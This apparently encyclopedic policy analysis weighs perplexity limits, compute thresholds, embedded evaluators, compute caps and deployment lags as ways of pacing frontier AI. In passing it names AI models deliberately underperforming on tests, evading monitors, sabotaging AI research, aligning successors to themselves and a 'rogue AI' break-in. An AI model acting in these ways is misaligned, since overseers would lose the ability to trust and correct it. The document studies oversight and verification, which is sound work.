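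Kaplan's main concern is that a company loses almost nothing by getting a bad perplexity score. Customers don't buy a model for its low perplexity, and the company's own staff don't use it for that either. By contrast, he argues, a company that wants to look weaker on a capability index such as the ECI has to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors can catch the lie more easily. Even a company acting in good faith would have a reason to choose the training method with the higher loss when two methods are equally good.

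The contrast is weaker for unreleased models, because customers can't pay to use them and check their benchmark scores as they can with released models.

Kaplan's argument leaves out the possibility that a company deliberately gaming the limit could be caught. Developers use loss to plan training runs, so a company that worsened its official score would still want to know the real one. It would have to keep a second set of figures, which auditors could find or employees could report.

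### How serious the problem is

Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, called perplexity "very Goodhartable". He was sure that a developer could raise a model's perplexity while doing only trivial harm to the capabilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could game it fairly easily by sabotaging the model's score on a given dataset.

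Stein-Perlman and Davidmanheim are mostly talking about different things. Stein-Perlman means deliberate sabotage, and Davidmanheim concedes that case. His claim makes most sense for the gradual distortion that happens when developers work towards a score without trying to cheat. This distortion is severe for benchmarks, since a company can train for the particular skills they test, while predicting varied text covers too much to train for so narrowly. Davidmanheim's point matters more for tracking progress, but Stein-Perlman's matters more for a binding limit, because companies would gain from sabotage.

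Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, come down between the two. All three work at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. They think the measure is gameable, but less so than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. They would rely on competent technical auditors, who would do two things:

- **Read the training code and data.** An auditor who found a meaningless marker at 4% of positions would ask what it was for.
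- **Try to bring out hidden ability.** The auditor gives the base model some extra training, called elicitation, and sees whether its score improves suspiciously fast.

Testers could make the second check routine by giving every base model the same short extra training on ordinary text before they measure its loss. The loss of the model in the example would fall from 0.73 back to about 0.69, while the loss of a model that had not been inflated would hardly change. The extra training would also undo much of the effect of an unfinished learning-rate schedule or an unusual data format.

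Auditors would have more trouble deciding what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues ask how auditors should treat a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in blanks, or that adopts a strange tokenizer. Developers have used the first two methods for ordinary engineering reasons, so an auditor could not infer bad intent from them. Some training data might also worsen perplexity in ways that elicitation can't easily undo.

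Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses, and companies could then amend the standard. That is a sensible way to start, but it assumes companies will accept amendments that hurt them. Companies would be more likely to accept such amendments if the first agreement already let the third party change the test.

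### What an outsider would need to see

At present outsiders see only the scores that each company decides to publish. The table shows what further access would add.

| Access | What an outsider could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | whether the trend looks plausible | the company may have made up or distorted the scores |
| An interface that returns the base model's probabilities | the score on secret text | the company may have connected a different model |
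| The weights, with computers to train them | whether a little training lowers the loss sharply | a better model may exist elsewhere in the company |
| Training code, data and records | how the company made the base model, and which products it became | the records may omit a training run |
| Logs of all computing, and free contact with staff | whether the company has hidden a run | the logs may be incomplete, and staff may keep quiet |

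An ordinary chatbot subscription isn't on the list because it gives access only to the finished model, and usually not to its probabilities. Outsiders can test open-weight base models, as Ivanov did, although he had to trust that each was the real starting point of its finished model.

Self-reported figures still have some value, as Cotra and Denain's analysis of OpenAI's figures shows. But nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the measurement, and the figures date from a time when a low loss made a company look good, so they are poor evidence of how honestly a company would report once a low loss meant it had to stop.

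To tie a score to a product, a company could make a digital fingerprint of the base model's weights when pretraining ends. Changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint, so evaluators could later confirm that they had tested the same file. They would also have to confirm that the product was built from those weights. To allow this, the developer could save copies of the model throughout training and let a verifier rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of it. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud studied protocols of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Shavit now works at OpenAI and was one of the employees who answered Davidmanheim.

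### Embedded evaluators

Kaplan proposes that embedded evaluators verify the measurements on models that outsiders cannot otherwise use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as training and compute information, would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluation suits perplexity well because an evaluator inside the company could see the private test code and the weights, and then publish only whether the model is above or below the limit.

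Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR may already have seen Anthropic's loss figures. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has no inside information but strongly suspects that the figures are in the unredacted version of METR's report on the company.

OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Depending on what each assessment needs, the four can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including saved copies of models, source code and training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September.

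The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not base-model scores. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to "selected" models and training checkpoints. That may be enough to find out whether training encourages models to subvert their overseers. But to verify a limit, evaluators have to know that no other model has crossed it, which they can't learn from models the company selects.

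The agreement also restricts what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo about an undeclared base model and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the pilot, but the public might still learn only that a question remained open.

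More than 100 researchers and practitioners, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had asked for stronger terms in September by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have:

- access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees
- full editorial control, with redactions only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security
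- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report
- no other significant business with the company.

Goodfire might not meet the last condition. Its findings will go primarily to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire.

Evaluators need some influence as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. For a perplexity limit, companies could agree that nobody may use a new base model until an evaluator has confirmed its score. The test would take little time compared with the training run.

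### Hidden and stolen models

A company could secretly cross the limit by training two base models and submitting the weaker one. It could use the stronger one for research, or to write training data for models that comply, without ever selling it. Tests of released models would miss the stronger model. Apollo similarly argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that safety tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

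Hiding a model from embedded evaluators would be harder, because training takes a lot of computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything it runs on its chips, with details such as the user, model and data. Dean and Larsen want to verify how much computing goes into making AI more capable, but the same logs could reveal an undeclared base model. They admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

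A 6% error may be too large for this purpose. For a hypothetical company with a million chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 6% of capacity adds up to 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. By 机器之心's account, that is more than Anthropic needed for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. An evaluator would have to look for individual suspicious runs as well as check the total.

Employees could also expose a secret training run, which would involve engineers, data specialists and whoever approves the use of the chips. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and protects certain employees who report violations. If a company wrote the perplexity limit into its framework, a secret run would break state law. But the protection mainly covers staff who work on safety risks, so the people training the base model might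 not qualify.

Kaplan thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming the measure, The Rupture Brief reports. Regulators can demand documents and punish false statements. Scrutiny would work better against obvious fraud, such as keeping a second set of loss figures, than against a training choice that has a plausible technical excuse.

Checks on the original company would not reveal what a thief does with a stolen model. Someone who copied a base model with a loss of 0.71 could continue pretraining it below a limit of 0.70 on computers that evaluators don't inspect. The company's records would remain accurate, and its score would not change. If the thief used the model only privately, the first sign of a problem might be the theft itself, if the company noticed it.

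## Perplexity limits compared with compute thresholds

Existing laws on frontier AI use training compute, counted in FLOP, and don't mention perplexity. A company can't lower its FLOP count by sabotaging a test, though it can miscount operations or hide them.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. The California details below come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York details come from a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

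| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties | test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | as in California, plus a disclosure statement to a state regulator |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
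| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In both states, the fines and the heaviest duties, such as the safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The EU threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses none, and the European Commission can put a smaller model under the same rules or change the number without a new law. California's law is less flexible. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

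None of these thresholds forbids training a larger model. A developer that passes 10^26 FLOP has to publish and report more, but can then train at 10^27. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Pachocki's limit, by contrast, would require a developer to stop until monitoring had improved.

California may add its own limit. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

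A limit needs a more accurate measure than a threshold that triggers duties such as reporting. If a limit wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer gives up a training run and perhaps a product, rather than just writing an unnecessary report.

### How developers count compute

For an ordinary language model, a standard approximation gives the compute used in pretraining:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

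A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the American ones. (If only some of the parameters are active for each token, the formula uses the active ones.)

A developer can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 50,000 chips take 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

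Under both state laws, the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If the developer of the model above used another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the model's total would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rules also differ on synthetic data and distillation. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as Epoch AI notes, whereas Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, now revoked, did not. An early version of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website also covered models made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The final version has the same definition as California's law and no separate rule for distilled models.

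### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December, the day Kaplan published his reply to Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some had taken far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

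The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification on X reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it covers roughly what the state laws count. However, McCandlish did not say which models were below the line. In a comment under that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest lines of models, could both be above it.

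The disclosure shows that a Claude model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, which defines the term by compute alone. The developer of such a model would not have to publish a safety report for it or tell the state about a critical incident involving it, although the law encourages reporting these incidents.

A company that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP is still a "frontier developer", and its safety staff are legally protected when they report catastrophic risks from its smaller models. A company that never crossed the line would escape these rules too. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research.

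Kaplan argues that pretraining loss is a much better guide to models' abilities than total training compute, because algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in those abilities. This supports one part of Pachocki's proposal, although Kaplan objects to a limit based on loss.

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has asked for 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the request more credible, although the extra burden would be modest because Anthropic already publishes safety reports with its models.

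McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have changed this. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" in the law involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was none of these, however much compute its models had used.

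### Why compute became a weaker guide

Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind had already explained in 2025 why compute thresholds were becoming less reliable. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute usually produced a stronger model. Developers have since found other ways to improve models.

Reasoning training is the clearest example of a large gain in capability from little added compute. On a test of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and spent less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute on the reasoning training. A legal count of training compute would include that amount, but the total would hardly change.

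Distillation creates a different gap, because regulators who count only the small model's training miss most of the compute behind its performance. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Regulators also usually miss the compute used for reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning. A model can also do more when its users give it tools such as web search, which requires no extra training compute.

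Perplexity has only some of the weaknesses of compute thresholds. If distillation or synthetic data makes a base model better at predicting text, its perplexity falls, however little compute the developer used. Perplexity, however, leaves out reasoning training entirely, whereas a compute count includes it but gives it too little weight. Neither measure accounts for tools.

### The two measures side by side

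| | Training compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Known before training? | yes, from the plan for the run | only as a forecast |
| Tied to ability? | loosely | more closely for base models |
| Robust to better algorithms? | no | yes in pretraining, no in post-training |
| Comparable between developers? | mostly | only with a common test |
| Verifiable from outside? | partly, through chips and data centres | no, without access to the base model |

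Before training, a developer can forecast loss from small models, so the difference between perplexity limits and compute thresholds matters more for a regulator. A regulator can check a planned number of operations with simple arithmetic but would need the developer's research data to check a forecast of loss. A developer can also misjudge its compute, for example if it later decides to add a lot of reinforcement learning.

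Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5 and o3 is also an argument against compute limits. GPT-4.5 was a very large model and probably took more compute than o3, so a compute limit set between the two would also have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Perplexity limits work better when companies use different amounts of compute to reach the same level. If one company needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a given loss and another needs 3 × 10^25, their base models are probably about equally capable, but a compute limit would treat them differently.

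**Better algorithms.** Patel and Han's experiments suggest that efficiency rose 44-fold from 2019 to 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a developer in 2030 could match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2026 with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be below even the European threshold. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP would offset less than four years of progress, or about two years if AI research agents raised the rate to a tripling each year.

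A perplexity limit would not need such corrections for better pretraining, which is its main advantage over compute.

**Comparisons between developers.** One company's FLOP is the same as another's, apart from differences in counting rules, whereas perplexity needs a common test.

**Outside checks.** Chips and data centres are physical, so outsiders can estimate a company's computing capacity from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. These estimates don't show how much compute went into a particular model. A company with a million chips of the speed used above could perform 10^26 operations in about three days, and much of its hardware may be serving customers or running experiments. The number format adds uncertainty because chips usually perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, though Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

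McCandlish's disclosure is itself evidence of this problem, because outsiders had been overestimating a number that they were supposed to be able to check.

Under SB 53, when the Department of Technology recommends a new definition of a frontier model, it must aim for one that is simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets all three criteria better than perplexity does. But the department must also ensure that the definition covers models at the frontier, and after McCandlish's disclosure it can hardly recommend keeping the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

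### The case for compute

The legal thresholds are meant only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, which does not require ranking models precisely. Epoch AI expects the strongest abilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. It also notes that developers decide roughly how much compute to use in advance and that auditors can check the amount afterwards. If better pretraining algorithms were the only problem, regulators could solve it by updating the threshold from time to time.

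Better algorithms may also help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token. In the example, the design makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A developer with little compute would then gain much less from the design than a frontier company. To the extent that real algorithms behave this way, compute remains a better guide to who can build the strongest models than one would expect from the average rate of algorithmic progress.

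Kaplan agrees that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, even though most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Unlike a threshold for single runs, proposals to cap a developer's total compute address this spending.

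Measuring compute could reveal developers who never joined an agreement, which is perhaps the best reason to keep doing it. Nobody can test the perplexity of a model they don't know exists, but a government may notice a large data centre or an unusual purchase of chips.

McCandlish's figures imply that this kind of detection would also be harder. backslashN calls them bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such framework, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. At the speed used above, 10,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 14 megawatts, far less than the largest AI data centres do.

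Inspectors would also have to look beyond the best-known companies, because the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, so matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. This rough estimate suggests that inspectors have lost some, but not all, of their margin.

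### Using both

An agreement could use compute to decide whose models need testing and perplexity to decide who has to stop. For example, a developer planning to use more than 10^25 FLOP would notify an outside evaluator, who would later test the base model on the common text. Universities and small companies would rarely have to take part, since 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach that total.

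The 10^25 figure would have to fall as algorithms improved. Alternatively, the agreement could cover all the base models a company trains after its first one above that figure, whatever their compute. This would stop a company from escaping the test by training more efficiently, which is how frontier Claude models came to fall below the American thresholds. Epoch AI also suggests regulating at the level of the organisation.

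Compute records would also help evaluators catch a company that inflates its perplexity. In the earlier example, a company used meaningless markers to raise its model's loss from 0.69 to 0.73. If the floor is 0.40 and the scaling law Liu gives holds, reaching a loss of 0.73 should take less than half as much compute as reaching 0.69. An evaluator with access to the records would see that the company had apparently wasted more than half of its training compute, and could ask why.

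The evaluators would need to see how the company divides its compute between training, experiments and other work. Anthropic has begun to publish such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee Anthropic's agents. The company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these measures.

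## Other ways to slow development and how they compare

Ten days after Pachocki's essay, Larsen and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which has its own proposals for slowing AI, published an assessment of perplexity limits. They considered a simple version in which, for at least the next few months, developers wouldn't train any model with a lower perplexity than existing ones. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other forms of pacing.

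### The AI Futures Project's assessment

Pachocki's essay names four difficulties with perplexity: companies' figures are hard to compare, the measure isn't tied to tests that developers can act on, it misses progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about most of these problems. They think a third party could fairly easily make a common dataset. The lack of practical tests and the unknown floor make it hard to choose when to stop, but Larsen and colleagues want developers to slow down now anyway, because they consider alignment, security and society's readiness for recursive self-improvement all inadequate. That argument is persuasive only to people who share their view of the danger. A developer who thinks today's models are safe enough would still need a reason to stop at one value rather than another.

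They take progress after pretraining more seriously. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a "superhuman AI researcher", which could most likely build even smarter AI despite the limit. So they think a lasting slowdown will need other restrictions too.

They still support the proposal as it stands. A weak standard might crowd out better ones, but they think the benefit of having any real standard outweighs that risk, since developers could extend it later. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR similarly called perplexity a natural metric for limits "in many potential pacing regimes".

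### How much time a limit would gain

Lifland, one of the three, has estimated the effect of a related measure, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues. In the project's forecasting model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

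The researchers make up most of the six-week delay because they keep working until the run starts. The run then uses better methods and produces a better model than if it had started on time.

A perplexity limit would probably last longer than six weeks, but it has the same weakness. Ivanov's finding that a limit could roughly halve progress is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because Ivanov's figure covers progress while the limit applies, and Lifland's includes what happens afterwards. Suppose AI normally gains one point of capability a month, and a limit halves that for a year. The table shows when a company would reach each level if it then caught up fully in three months, and if it instead went back to one point a month.

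| Points gained | No limit | Limit lifted, company catches up | Limit lifted, normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | month 6 | month 12 | month 12 |
| 9 | month 9 | month 13 | month 15 |
| 12 | month 12 | month 14 | month 18 |
| 15 | month 15 | month 15 | month 21 |

The company that catches up reaches 6 points six months late but 15 points on time, so it gains the last 9 points in three months, three times the normal speed. If more capable models are more dangerous, the company has rushed through a more dangerous stage than the one it delayed.

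### Progress that accumulates behind the limit

The main objection to limiting models but not research is that developers would "keep accumulating algorithmic progress", as Stein-Perlman wrote in a comment under Davidmanheim's post. He added that if China stole the methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an overhang. Besides theft, they worry that developers could relax the standard, or that one company could break it and quickly return close to the original trend. Lorica reports that Anthropic made the same point in its reply to Pachocki.

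*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a similar argument against rules that only block dangerous models. A company with poor security can have its methods stolen even if it never builds a dangerous model. Westover also compares such rules to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A perplexity limit adds another problem, because developers don't know at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous.

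One reply, from AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, is that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been.

Pachocki's series of limits makes a sudden end less likely. If developers agree on a second limit of 0.65 before they lift one of 0.70, a company whose new methods could take it straight to 0.55 still has to stop at 0.65. This is a good reason to negotiate the next limit early, though a second limit doesn't protect against thieves or a company that abandons the agreement.

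Catching up may also be harder than it sounds. Companies waiting at the limit couldn't test their new methods at full scale, so some of their accumulated progress would turn out to be worthless.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay. Developers might also lift the limit gradually, or never. They add that Pachocki's version would create a little less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training could continue.

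They point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves something unused. A company that moves chips away from research can move them back, and a company that delays using a new model internally still has the model. But a thief can steal methods and models far more easily than chips, which favours schemes that leave chips idle or serving customers.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage over China is having about nine times the AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. More chips allow more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so China would close only part of the gap by stealing American methods. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP weakens this argument, because a country with a ninth of America's compute can still do training runs of that size.

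The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has a better answer to the theft problem. If American companies slowed their research, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and less capable models to learn from. This is a reason to limit research as well as models.

### Caps on computing for research

Stein-Perlman's favourite way to do this is a cap on the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. He recommends the scheme that Dean and Larsen published at pacing-ai.com:

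1. The company logs every job on its chips and converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments, preparing data, training, and the agents that do such work.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
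4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capability research from 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that an actual cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. A company that cuts research from 66% to 15% of its compute keeps 23% of its research compute. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's spending, its research compute will return to the original amount after about 13 months.

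The same calculation shows that a fixed share sets research back only once, after which research compute grows as fast as before. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of task length. Slowing progress permanently would therefore require the permitted share to keep falling or companies to buy fewer chips. The model rules out a software-only singularity by assuming that finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments.

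Dean and Larsen present the cap as a stopgap. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

How much a cap would slow research depends on how far researchers can do without experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

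With 23% of the compute and the same labour, research would progress at 51% of its former speed. If AI agents did all the research on the same capped chips, their labour would shrink too, and progress would fall to 23% of its former speed. A cap should therefore become more effective as companies automate research, which is when it matters most. These percentages depend on exponents that are only modelling assumptions.

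What a company does with the freed chips also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory takes extra compute for safety only from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous world. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. The model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so this result is not evidence against a long slowdown. But it suggests that Dean and Larsen's example, in which most of the freed compute goes to customers, gives safety research too little.

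The AI Futures Project's earlier version would require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. Auditors would have less need to decide whether a project is really about safety, because a company that labeled capability research as safety research would pay for it and share the benefits with every competitor.

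### Waiting periods before a model may do AI research

Stein-Perlman's second choice is a deployment lag, which restricts the AI models that help with research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a rule among five principles for legislation. After a company develops a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could use the model for other things in the meantime, so the rule would burden it much less than a ban on new models.

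In early December 2026, a 90-day wait would have kept Anthropic's researchers from using the company's November model to build its successors. They could still have used Fable 5.1, which came out in August. The November model scores 186.3 on the AECI, and Fable 5.1 scores 174.6.

Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. The white-collar delay is longer because the wait slows the loop again with each new model. These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the 60-to-90-day rule generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

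Amodei's word "significantly" could undermine that assumption. If it meant five AECI points, neither the step from Fable 5 to 5.1 (4.7 points) nor the step from 5.1 to 5.2 (4.8 points) would trigger a wait, although they add up to 9.5 points. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag, perhaps nine months, before a company's own researchers could use a model to build the next one. The public would then usually get the model first. A lag would also delay when an AI system could sabotage AI research or align its successor with itself. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would change little.

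According to the AI Futures Project, capping AI R&D at a fixed share of compute produces most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, whereas a deployment lag has more effect later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similarly good or slightly better overall. It favours combining the two if politics allows, and otherwise pushing for whichever is much more feasible.

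### Kaplan's combined measures

凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would combine pretraining loss with the other measures Anthropic has suggested: overall ability, evasion of monitoring, and AI's contribution to AI research.

The combination covers most of what perplexity misses. In particular, a measure of research speed can reveal progress that hasn't yet been used in a large model.

Tests of evasion give companies a better incentive than a perplexity limit does. The most obvious way to get a good result is to build a model that its monitors can follow, whereas a company can stay above a perplexity limit by making a strong model look weak. However, a model may underperform on purpose. For tests of research ability, the AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on the tasks to see what it can really do, and evaluators could try the same with tests of evasion.

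AI's contribution to research is the measure most relevant to recursive self-improvement, but also the hardest to agree on. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, because Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. If research had become 1.9 times as fast, and a limit applied once AI alone had made it 1.5 times as fast, the company would have to stop under METR's estimate, which puts AI's effect at about 1.7 times, but could continue under Tadepalli's, which puts it below 1.45.

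These measures slow development only if a rule sets out what happens at a certain value. Kaplan thinks they could be combined with Amodei's waiting period. For example, the score for overall ability could determine which new models have to wait.

### A full stop to training

Davidmanheim's proposal to stop all training until developers have agreed on rules is the simplest alternative. Taken literally, it would stop even the small runs on which researchers test new methods, so far less progress would accumulate than under a perplexity limit. It would also make most companies want to settle quickly, because every week without an agreement would delay all their next models. The company whose current model sells best might be an exception.

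The AI Futures Project describes a version that would be easier to check, in which companies may use their chips only to serve customers. It still expects some evasion, because companies could generate training data before the stop begins. Engineers would also keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Lifland supports pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

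Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to stop and later resume in a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of development as risks become clearer.

Timing is another problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can tell in advance when extra time will be most valuable. An early pause could use up political support while safety work achieves relatively little, and might leave less time for the critical period. The essay recommends measures that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate.

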